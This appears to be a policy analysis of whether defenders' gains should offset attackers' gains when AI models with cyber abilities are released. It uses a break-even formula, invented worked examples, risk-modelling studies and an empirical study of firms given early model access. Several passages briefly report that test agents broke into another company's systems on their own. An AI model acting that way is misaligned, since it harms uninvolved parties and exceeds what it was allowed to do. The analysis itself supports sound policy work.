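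Access also depends on nationality. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to the best models as a privilege that the producing state, in practice the US or China, can withdraw within days, even from allies. A hospital in a country without access faces the same attackers as an American hospital. If its government had relied on American models, a decision in Washington could leave the hospital without its AI defences.

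Supporters of tiered access reply that helping large firms also protects smaller organisations. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, and refusing Microsoft the model would not help the hospital. OpenAI says it gives priority to companies whose work can protect thousands or millions of others, and it plans to reach small organisations through intermediaries such as companies that manage security for many clients. This reply is persuasive for widely used software that updates itself. It fails where the hospital runs equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues patches, or specialised software that no Glasswing partner maintains.

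The total benefit can be positive even when it is unequally distributed, but a developer can't justify the losses simply by pointing to the total, because the people who bear them haven't agreed to the exchange and usually receive no compensation. One practical response is to judge a release partly by its effect on the worst-protected organisations. Subsidies like OpenAI's for Daybreak access help these organisations if they have staff who can use that access.

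### Why a safeguard threshold may not need netting

Being clear about what a capability threshold is for resolves some of the dispute. If crossing it only means that a developer must add safeguards, the developer has to judge whether the model is dangerous enough to need them, not whether it is good or bad for the world. Defenders' gains don't affect that judgment, just as morphine's benefits don't remove the need for a pharmacy to lock it up.

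There is also a practical case for leaving defenders out at this stage. Advocates of differential access, the strategy of shaping who gets AI cyber tools so that defenders come out ahead, accept that real-world risk is what matters. But assessing it would require a separate model of each kind of AI-assisted attack and an estimate of the effect of wide access on the offence–defence balance. That estimate would depend on how easily and cheaply each side adopts the tools, each side's resources, and how much damage an attack could do. Because this is so hard, they use the model's cyber ability as a stand-in for risk.

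These advocates suggest a scale from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The developer tests several areas of cyber work and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The higher the level, the more selective the developer should be about access. Defender benefit counts at the next step, when the developer chooses which defenders to admit. It should consider how securely each defender could use the tool and how many other people depend on their work. The advocates want some defenders to have access to even the most dangerous models, and criticise developers for basing access decisions on harmful uses alone.

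Capability thresholds, used as a stand-in for risk, don't reflect changes in society's defences, as Koessler and colleagues noted. Developers can address this by reviewing the thresholds periodically, which is easier to check than counting each model's expected benefits in its risk rating.

A stronger reply is that safeguards can hinder legitimate users. Locking up morphine delays a pharmacist by a few seconds, while Astra's ordinary safeguards block nearly every request for a proof-of-concept exploit, no matter who makes it. When a threshold triggers restrictions like these, where it is set determines how many legitimate defenders the developer turns away. Tiered access addresses much of this objection, since a vetted defender can get most of the ability back.

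It can't answer the objection when a threshold triggers a halt, as OpenAI's Critical level does, because an unfinished model can't help any defender. Defenders have their strongest claim to consideration here, since a halt of several months could use up most of a four-to-seven-month window. That claim is a reason to work faster on the safeguards, or to give a few defenders supervised use of what already exists, but it doesn't make the missing safeguards less necessary. A developer that can't contain its model may end up attacking the people it hoped to protect, as OpenAI did in July.

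### What each argument supports

The table sorts the arguments by the three decisions that defender benefit could affect.

| Argument | A higher threshold | General release | Access for vetted defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence use the same skills | No, since either side could gain more | No, for the same reason | Yes, if vetting works |
| Safeguards turn away legitimate defenders | Only where vetting can't help | Partly, for defenders whom vetting can't reach | Yes |
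| Open-weight models will catch up | Only for abilities they already have | Only for abilities they already have | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Heavy investment can favour defence (Garfinkel and Dafoe) | Only with evidence that defenders find most flaws | Only with evidence that defenders find most flaws | Yes, if few attackers get in |
| Attackers need one gap and fixes spread slowly | No | No | Yes, for defenders who control repairs |
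| Small gains don't repay a catastrophe | No | No | Yes, for repairs to critical systems, with tight security |
| Gains and losses fall on different people | No | Unclear, since small defenders and all attackers get the model | Yes, if the programme reaches beyond large firms |
| A threshold only triggers safeguards | No | Neither for nor against | Compatible |

Almost every row supports vetted access, including several arguments usually made against counting defender benefit. A higher threshold has the least support, and the best case for one depends more on what attackers can already get than on the benefit to defenders. Once anyone can download a model that does a certain job well, safeguards against that job on a hosted model stop few attackers and still obstruct defenders. A developer could then reasonably raise its threshold above that ability. On the evidence of late 2026, this might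 apply to finding ordinary flaws in web applications, where open-weight models matched or beat several closed ones. It doesn't apply to writing new exploits for hardened software, the ability that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical.

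## Can the net effect of a release be calculated?

The formula for a release's net effect is simple, but nobody has measured all of its inputs. Researchers have done much more to estimate how much AI helps attackers than how many attacks defenders would stop with the same model, though both matter equally to the result. The formula is still useful because it shows how much defenders would have to gain to offset the help to attackers, and which unknowns could reverse the result.

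### The break-even condition

Start with what cyberattacks cost in a year without the release:

expected yearly loss = serious attempts × chance of success × average loss

A serious attempt means someone trying to break into a particular target, which excludes the automated probing that every machine on the internet receives. Suppose a release raises the number of attempts by a fraction a, because attacks become cheaper and more people can carry them out. It also raises the chance of success by a fraction s. Defenders who use the model then cut the chance of success by a fraction d. If L is the old loss:

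new loss = L × (1 + a) × (1 + s) × (1 − d)

The release breaks even when the three brackets multiply to one, which happens when:

d = 1 − 1 / ((1 + a) × (1 + s))

If defenders cut attackers' success rate by more than this, losses fall. L cancels out, so the break-even point doesn't depend on how much cyberattacks cost today.

| Attempts rise by | Chance of success rises by | Defenders must cut success by |
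|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 13% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 400% | 100% | 90% |

Attackers can increase their attempts without limit, but defenders can't cut the success rate by more than 100%. A tool that makes attacks very cheap is therefore hard to offset, even if it makes no single attack more likely to work.

The formula holds the average loss per break-in fixed. If attackers also did 10% more damage per break-in, the formula would need a fourth bracket of 1.1, and the break-even cut in the second row would rise from 44% to 49%.

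### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Attackers make 100,000 serious attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million, so the yearly loss is $10 billion.

A developer releases a model to everyone. Attempts rise by 50% to 150,000, and attackers' chance of success rises by 20%, from 10% to 12%. If defenders didn't use the model, attackers would succeed 18,000 times and cause $18 billion in losses. But defenders use it to halve the chance of success to 6%, which leaves 9,000 break-ins and $9 billion in losses, $1 billion a year less than before the release.

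Defenders only narrowly exceeded the 44% cut needed to break even, achieving 50%. At 40%, the loss would have been $10.8 billion and the release would have done more harm than good.

The result also assumes that defenders are equally good at stopping the attacks that would have happened anyway and the extra ones the model made possible. If they halve the success rate of the first group but do nothing about the second, the first costs $5 billion and the second $8 billion, for a total of $13 billion.

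Now suppose the release also adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that costs $300 billion. That raises the expected yearly loss by $1.5 billion, to $10.5 billion, so the release that seemed to save $1 billion a year would instead cost $0.5 billion.

An added chance of just over one in 300 a year would outweigh the saving. The release could also lower the chance, if defenders used the model to repair critical systems.

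The size of ordinary losses matters again once the catastrophe is included. The release saves 10% of ordinary losses, so if those were $20 billion instead of $10 billion, the $2 billion saved would outweigh the added $1.5 billion. Judging whether this release does good therefore requires accurate figures for both ordinary cybercrime and the rare disaster.

### Comparing with restricted access

The developer could instead give the model only to vetted defenders. Some capability would still leak through stolen accounts, so suppose attempts rise by 10% and success by 5%. Fewer defenders would have the model, so they would cut success by only 30%. The yearly chance of the catastrophe would rise by 0.1 percentage points.

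| | No release | General release | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | $10bn | $9bn | $8.1bn |
| Added expected loss from catastrophe | – | $1.5bn | $0.3bn |
| Total | $10bn | $10.5bn | $8.4bn |
| Change from no release | – | $0.5bn worse | $1.6bn better |

Defenders gain less from vetted access than from a general release, but vetted access does better overall because attackers gain much less. This would be true even if there were no risk of catastrophe. A developer that ignored that risk and compared a general release only with no release would calculate a saving of $1 billion and might go ahead, even though vetted access would save nearly twice as much.

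Different numbers could reverse this result. If the vetted defenders cut attackers' success by only 10%, perhaps because most of them own few of the systems that criminals attack, vetted access would cost $10.7 billion in total, slightly worse than a general release. A developer therefore has to do the comparison and can't assume from this example that restricting a model is always better.

### What the formula leaves out

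The formula ignores timing within the year, but attackers may benefit before defenders do. Suppose attackers get their full benefit on the day of the general release, while defenders need six months to install patches and get no benefit until then. Ordinary losses rise from $5 billion to $9 billion in the first half of the year, then fall to $4.5 billion in the second. The first-year total is $13.5 billion, which is $3.5 billion more than without the release. At a saving of $1 billion a year afterwards, recovering that extra loss takes another three and a half years.

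By then attackers would probably have had an equally good model from someone else, so the later savings can't all count as effects of this release. A proper calculation would estimate a, s and d month by month, with and without the release.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between victims. Suppose that large companies bear $6 billion of the original $10 billion and small organisations bear $4 billion. After the general release, the companies' losses halve to $3 billion, while the small organisations' losses rise to $6 billion. The total is again $9 billion, but small organisations lose 50% more than they did before the release.

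Finally, a, s and d describe human attackers and the people who resist them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no human attacker had picked the target. A developer could add a separate term for harm that a model does by itself, but the rest of the formula doesn't help to estimate it. Not releasing a model doesn't reduce that term to zero, since OpenAI was still testing those agents when they broke in.

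### How much do cyberattacks cost now?

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use almost the same formula. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the loss expected without AI and add up the differences. Their aim is to translate companies' differently worded thresholds into a common unit, expected yearly harm. (They report that Anthropic's policy rewrite of February 2026 dropped its cyber category altogether.)

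For the current loss, Anterola and colleagues rely on an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures for global security spending. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound because many victims never report.

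A tenfold range wouldn't matter for the simple break-even condition, where L cancels out, but it matters a great deal when comparing ordinary savings with a rare catastrophe. The $500 billion also includes spending on defence, so if a release led companies to spend more on security and suffer fewer break-ins, the extra spending would count as a loss in a net calculation.

To compare a general release with a restricted one, as the invented example did, Anterola and colleagues set the exposure from a public model offered through the developer's own servers at 1. Gated access gets a value below 1, and open weights can get a value above 1. But they chose the success rates, attack volumes and exposure values for illustration, and they say the evidence is weakest for the effect of release conditions. They also set defenders' gains from AI to zero and say a matching model of defence still needs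 to be developed.

### Nine models of attacks

The most detailed estimates of what attackers gain from AI come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. Each of its nine models pairs a kind of attacker with a kind of target. The models cover phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by the most capable states.

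Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Multiplying the first two gives the number of attempts in the formula above.

To estimate the chance of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, to split an attack into steps such as gaining access, moving through the network and stealing data. Every included step must succeed, so if an attack has five steps and each works 80% of the time, the attack works 33% of the time. AI that raised each step to 90% would raise the total to 59%, an increase of about 80%. Small improvements at every step can therefore produce a large s.

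The same arithmetic applies to defenders. If they halve an attacker's chance of success at one necessary step, they halve the chance that the whole attack succeeds, provided the attacker cannot bypass that step. So the models could include defenders' gains quite easily.

The team first used incident data and expert review to estimate losses in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 capture-the-flag challenges) and BountyBench (40 real flaws). For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, they put this question to nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they had approached. Each expert gave 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others, and then revised them.

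Asking people to do this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing thousands of random values from the estimates to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

With the best AI of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Losses rose further with an AI that could solve every benchmark task, which may be closer to the models of late 2026. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the product of a workshop on the field's methods, attributes them to a mixture of greater ability, faster work and lower barriers to entry.

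### How uncertain are these estimates?

The two scenarios in which losses fell, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, show how fragile the numbers are. The language model's rationale was that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the apparent drop in risk also came from its ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so lowered the average.

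Human experts and the language model both gave estimates for the small-company scenario, so the team could compare them. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

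The human experts also disagreed with one another, particularly about quantities and about more capable AI. In the simulation based on their answers, a few very high estimates pulled the average loss above the middle half of the results. One expert was asked to adjust a baseline and gave a figure only a third as large, and another gave the same estimate however difficult the task was.

The catastrophe in the invented example is the part that such a method handles worst. The team asked experts about average damage, and people find it hard to include a rare disaster in an average. The team thinks modeling extreme losses separately would be better, and notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed some amount.

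They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, since determined people could get past most safeguards at the time. A developer assessing a well-protected model would need to multiply the estimates by the chance that attackers obtain those abilities. The team warns that its results can't yet show the change in total risk, which someone deciding on a release would want to know, because nine narrow scenarios don't cover all cybercrime.

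These models leave out defenders' responses to AI because the authors expected attackers to adopt it faster, though they say the models could readily include those responses. In the formula's terms, the project estimates a and s, adds changes in damage, and sets d to zero. BountyBench could supply some evidence about defence because it also tests whether an AI can patch the flaws, though not whether anyone installs the patches.

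### Measuring the cost of an attack

Another approach is to estimate how much cheaper AI makes an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks. It compares this to how economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" analyzes more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selects seven kinds of attack to represent them, including phishing, malware and denial of service. It uses breach records and expert interviews to find the stages of each attack that take the most time, money or skill. A model that automates one of these stages could let many more people carry out the attack, while help with an easy stage changes little. The framework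 therefore tests models at the demanding stages and scores how much they reduce the time, money or skill required.

Their test model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them do more, without giving them new abilities. That result is far out of date, but the method doesn't depend on it.

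A fall in the cost of an attack helps explain why a rises. If the cost per attempt halved and criminals spent the same amount overall, they would make twice as many attempts. The increase might be larger if cheaper attacks drew in new criminals, or smaller if criminals had too few ways to launder the extra proceeds. Rodriguez and colleagues don't convert costs into a number of attacks or a yearly loss.

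They do want to help defenders, by showing where AI lowers attackers' costs most and therefore where to strengthen defences, but they don't measure what defenders gain. The same method could be applied to defenders, by estimating how much a model lowers the cost of finding a flaw, testing the patch and installing it.

### The phishing case

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes estimating cyber risk with Bayesian networks, a method that can account for defenders. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each showing that one variable affects the probability of another. When new evidence changes one variable, the calculation updates everything that depends on it.

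They chose phishing as their example. Some variables in the network describe the attack, such as how well the AI writes and how believable the email is. Others describe the defence, such as the share of phishing emails that filters catch and how quickly defenders adapt. The final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email. SaferAI also used Bayesian networks, but its networks have no variable for how defenders respond to AI.

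Jackson and colleagues collected evidence that AI helps both attackers and defenders. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, fully automated phishing emails tailored to each recipient got 54% of people to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails and about the same as emails written by human experts. In the same study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

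These figures allow a rough illustrative calculation, which neither paper makes. Suppose nobody had a filter before, and attackers now send the same number of emails but use AI to tailor them. Clicks rise from 12 to 54 per 100 emails, so s is 350%, and defenders must stop 78% of the emails to break even under the formula.

A filter that catches 97.25% of phishing emails more than offsets the attackers' gain from AI for anyone who has it. To offset that gain across all recipients, about 80% of them would need the filter, or about 91% if AI also doubled the number of emails.

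The defenders' tool is better than the attackers' in this calculation, but the outcome still depends on how many people install it. The figures favor defenders in some ways, because attackers can test their emails against a filter and change them, and Jackson and colleagues warn that many AI-based countermeasures are expensive and break easily. The figures also disfavor defenders, because most people already had some kind of filter. A click also does not always cause a loss.

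Jackson and colleagues don't assign final probabilities in their network or estimate phishing risk. They call the network illustrative and expect collecting the inputs to take the most work. Reports from security companies are a major source, for instance, but may exaggerate a threat the companies are paid to stop. An industry group observed 311% more phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 than in the second quarter of 2020, but that period began before capable language models were widely available, so AI can't account for all of the increase.

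### Do any of the models count defenders' gains?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models whether releasing open weights leaves society better or worse off when attackers and defenders would otherwise get the capability at different times. The model includes parameters for defence, but six quantities it needs have not been measured. They include how access to an AI model turns into tested protection on real systems, how much more defensive work gets done when more people take part, and how the cost of turning a capability into protection compares with the cost of turning it into an attack.

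Those are largely the components of d. The paper points to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July 2026 to check and rank flaws found with AI and pass them to the defenders of government and critical infrastructure. It should help findings reach the people who can fix them, but we can't infer the value of any defensive parameter from its existence.

| Work | What it estimates | Result or range | Defenders' gains |
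|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | How far AI lowers the cost of attacks | 11 of 50 challenges solved; no estimate of losses | Not measured, though the method guides where to defend |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Expected yearly loss in nine scenarios | Losses rise in seven; human and AI estimates of the increase differ by more than ten times in places | Left out |
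| Jackson and colleagues | Chance that an employee opens a malicious email | Illustrative network with no final estimate | Included as variables, without final values |
| Anterola and colleagues | Expected yearly loss under different release conditions | $500bn without AI (90% interval $100bn to $1tn) | Set to zero |
| *Who Does Withholding Delay?* | Effect of open-weight release on welfare | Six needed quantities unmeasured | Included as parameters, without measured values |

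None of these five works contains a measured value of d for any model. Estimates for the attackers' side are further along, but they are mostly expert judgement.

### Is a bad estimate better than none?

Some researchers think that putting a number on the risk would mislead people. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is a model argument that a developer could use to show that its system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It deliberately sets no numerical limit, because tying test results to one would imply a precision that nobody can achieve yet. The SaferAI team replies in effect that vague words hide disagreements, while a published number lets experts see which assumption they dispute. Aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop reliable estimates, and they started with poor ones.

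The two positions are closer than they look, since the SaferAI team also advises against basing decisions on its exact figures. It thinks they are more useful for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. The break-even condition can be used in a similar way. A developer with only a rough estimate of attackers' gains can still work out how much defenders would have to gain to offset them, and then check whether anyone has seen defenders gain that much.

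A developer that publishes a net figure should also publish the range. In the invented example, suppose d is known only to lie between 30% and 60%, with every value equally likely. Ordinary losses after the general release then lie between $7.2 billion and $12.6 billion, with an average of $9.9 billion. The developer could truthfully announce an expected saving of $100 million a year, but the chance that the release reduces losses at all is only 52%.

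A single total can also hide the trade-off in a release. Ziosi and colleagues observe that there is little guidance on how to present AI risks without reducing many routes to harm to one simplified score. For the invented release, it would be more informative to state that ordinary losses probably fall by $1 billion a year and that the yearly chance of a $300 billion disaster rises by half a percentage point. People who disagree about whether to accept that trade-off could then argue from the same facts.

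Goemans and colleagues' safety case template assumes that the acceptable level of risk has been set by someone else and already accounts for the model's benefits, so the safety case doesn't consider benefits at all. This is sensible if a regulator or the public has set the level. If nobody has, a developer could follow the template faithfully and never weigh the benefits to defenders, or could choose a high level of acceptable risk and claim that it already accounted for the benefits.

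## What does the evidence show about who has gained so far?

Nobody has published an estimate of how much a model helps defenders stop attacks, but by the end of 2026 there was one careful study of what defenders did with a strong cyber model. The firms that had it found many more flaws in their software and repaired them about as quickly as before. Nobody has shown that attackers broke into fewer systems as a result. Attackers are clearly using AI too, mostly to do familiar things faster and more cheaply, but the evidence for that is individual cases and official warnings that don't quantify the harm.

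### A study of the firms that got Mythos Preview

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used the launch of Project Glasswing as a natural experiment. A publicly disclosed security flaw normally gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, an international list that records the date, the affected products and often who found the flaw. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026 and identified the firms whose products each one affected.

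Thirteen organisations have access to the model: the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April, but many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

Mosk's main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025, so none of them could have joined. As a check, he used 26 large firms from outside China that weren't launch partners, including security vendors, chip makers and banks. Some of these may have gained access on 2 June, when Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations without naming them, so he ends that comparison at the end of May.

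Mosk's method, difference-in-differences, compares growth in the two groups. Suppose the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew 2.4-fold after the launch while the Chinese firms' grew 1.1-fold. The method attributes the ratio, about 2.2, to access. This is right only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without access. Mosk tested this assumption by repeating the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier. He found no effect, as expected if the assumption holds.

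### What the firms found

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% in the six months after the launch. Each firm had been publishing an average of 29 flaws a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those more damaging than the median, rose about two and a half times, or by 23 per firm per month. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker could use over the internet without an account roughly doubled.

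With Mythos Preview, the number of flaws found rose about as much for those that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, as for those that crash the program. An AI model finds the crashing kind easily because the crash confirms a correct guess, so the gain would have been narrower if only their number had risen.

The firms also don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, whereas a backlog would have lengthened it.

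It is harder to say how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview. The best evidence that the model was responsible is that the firms' own security teams went from about four credited finds per firm per month to 32. But these finds account for only a third of the rise, or two fifths on a more generous count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Individual bug hunters had no access to the model. Some of the outside finds may have come from the 40 or so unnamed organisations that Anthropic also gave access to in April, and others from people using public AI tools, which were improving at the same time.

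### How far the effect shrinks

When the comparison group is the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the estimated increase falls from about 120% to about 40%. This smaller estimate is also less certain, with a standard error that implies a 95% interval from slightly below zero to about a doubling. However, Mosk ran a second test because only 13 organisations had access, and it gives a p-value of 0.03.

Part of the difference comes from timing, because this comparison covers only the first two months of official access, when the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. If Anthropic quietly admitted any of the 26 firms in April, the estimate would be even smaller.

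The smaller figure may still be more useful. Chinese firms couldn't buy any leading American model, so the comparison with them partly measures Mythos Preview against much weaker tools. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the best Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 21.4. A large American or European firm could use GPT-5.5 anyway. A developer needs to know how much its new model adds to that, which is the defenders' equivalent of marginal risk.

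Chinese firms also differ in ways that might distort the larger figure. They are smaller, and since 2021 Chinese law has required them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has restricted what they can share abroad. If China had tightened disclosure around April 2026, the effect would have been exaggerated. Mosk looked for signs of this and found none.

### Repairs kept pace, as far as anyone can see

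Finding more flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk checked this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records the dates. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing vendors fixed these flaws as quickly as before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, the organisations that package the operating system for users, still shipped fixes in a median of one day, though their security teams didn't have Mythos Preview.

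Before the launch, Glasswing vendors had fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days, so fixing vulnerabilities as quickly as before did not always mean fixing them quickly.

The larger problem is that the data leave out flaws that have been found but not disclosed. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month and hadn't yet disclosed most of them. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organisations. At that pace, publishing 10,000 flaws would take nearly two years, while open-weight models have tended to catch up within four to seven months. The comparison is rough, because the disclosures include minor flaws and the pace was still rising. But finding a flaw protects nobody until it is repaired, and a stolen list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to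 an attacker.

### Where the outside researchers went

Large vendors pay independent researchers to report flaws, and the model put those researchers in competition with the vendors' own teams. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than a researcher with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

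If this holds up, vetted access has a benefit that its critics tend to miss, because some of the human effort it displaces moves to software whose makers had no access. That would partly answer the complaint that Glasswing helped only the strongest companies. But the effect per person is tiny. Even researchers who did most of their work on Glasswing code each reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years. Their reports on that code were already drifting down during 2025, so the launch may not explain the whole fall.

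### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

Publishing a flaw also alerts attackers, who can use it against anyone slow to patch. Mosk dated attacks using two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The fall over three months was smaller and not statistically significant. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the share fell by about two thirds over three months but did not change significantly over one month. Mosk calls the decline suggestive but not established.

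The Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even when the number exploited doesn't. If a firm publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two, the share is 2%. If it then publishes 250 and attackers still use two, the share drops to 0.8%.

The falling share shows that attackers had little use for the extra flaws, at least at first, but it is not evidence of fewer attacks. Mosk's abstract concludes that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. That is a fair description of those flaws, but the benefit depends on whether attackers would have found them later, and the body of the paper is more cautious about this. If defenders were removing flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of zero-days used against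 Glasswing products should have fallen, but it stayed at about four a month. Mosk points out that attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's zero-days before the launch, so any fall would come later.

The numbers are also too small to detect a modest benefit. In the mildest case in the break-even table, defenders had to cut attackers' success by 13% to break even. If that meant 13% fewer exploited flaws, there would be about 34 in six months instead of 39. Chance alone would often move a count of 39 by six in either direction. Mosk's estimates rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms but not a moderate change either way.

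The number of exploited flaws is an imperfect measure of harm. One flaw in Windows could let criminals into thousands of companies, and another might be used by a single spy.

In the same data, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers had far more ready-made exploits but didn't use more of them. Mosk thinks this is to be expected if attackers have limited time and pick the most profitable flaws. AI agents that run attacks cheaply would loosen that limit, so attackers may start using more of these exploits.

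### What the study can't show about a general release

Anthropic chose large firms that repair their own widely used software, so the results are weak evidence of what a typical user of a public release would achieve.

More importantly, attackers didn't have the model. The study shows defenders' gains when the attackers' increases in the formula, a and s, are close to zero apart from leaks and the information in the disclosures. The results therefore support giving vetted firms early access, but they don't show whether it would be safe to give everyone the same model.

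The study also ends with the vendor's fix, so Mosk doesn't observe whether anyone installed it. Copy Fail did its damage at the installation stage. Six months is also a short period, especially since OpenAI released Astra to the public only in the last month.

### How attackers have used AI

Most of the specific claims about attackers come from security companies. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* relays three of them:

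- Microsoft reported on 1 October that AI has cut the time hackers need to find login details, move deeper into a network and steal data from days to minutes.
- Palo Alto Networks reported on 2 September that a human attacker had used a frontier model to breach a company's network autonomously in under ten hours. The firm estimated that several people would have needed about two weeks.
- Criminals with little programming skill used AI to build EvilTokens, a service that helped other criminals run phishing campaigns for a fee. It affected 10,000 organisations in 120 countries within six months, and Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September.

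EvilTokens comes closest to evidence of harm at scale, because there is both a count of victims and a plausible claim that its makers couldn't have built it alone. But most of those organisations would probably have received phishing emails from someone else, and "affected" may cover anything from a suspicious login to a serious theft. Palo Alto's case is more striking, but it is a single case and relies on an estimate of what humans would have done. The companies reporting these cases also sell protection against such attacks.

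AI attackers also have weaknesses. Horizon3, a firm that sells automated security testing, reported that 21 AI models fell for decoys such as fake login details 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading models and found that all of them broke into its test system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently. A defender who sets up and monitors decoys might therefore catch an AI attacker more easily than a human one. It is unclear how long this will last, since the models keep improving and attackers can warn them about decoys.

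The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, gives the broadest account. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By November, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Several sectors had encountered "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools, read the results and try again. Some attacks took services offline or gave the intruders a foothold.

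The NCSC stressed that the weaknesses weren't new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities an ordinary attacker lacked. The tools changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. That suggests AI is raising the number of attempts more than the chance that any one of them succeeds, although the NCSC published no figure for either.

A prominent case shows how little outsiders can learn about AI's role in an attack. In late November, a cyberattack forced the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to take online benefits services down. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reported that Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee the government was confirming the use of AI. The same day, Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI use. Neither Burnham nor Downing Street described what the AI had done, and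 a human team using ordinary automation could also work fast.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October, security firms disclosed critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of the world's websites. The firms had found the flaws with the help of AI. Cloudflare, a web security company, then saw hacking attempts surge into the millions.

Nobody has established that the attackers in this episode used AI, and criminals were scanning the internet for newly disclosed flaws long before language models existed. The episode does show a drawback of AI-assisted defence, which is that finding the flaws sooner also meant announcing them sooner, to website owners and attackers at the same time.

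Cloudflare counted attempts, many of which it blocks for its customers, not break-ins. Most were probably the sort of automated probing that the break-even formula leaves out. A useful measure of the damage would be how many sites were still unpatched when probed, and how many of those the attackers broke into.

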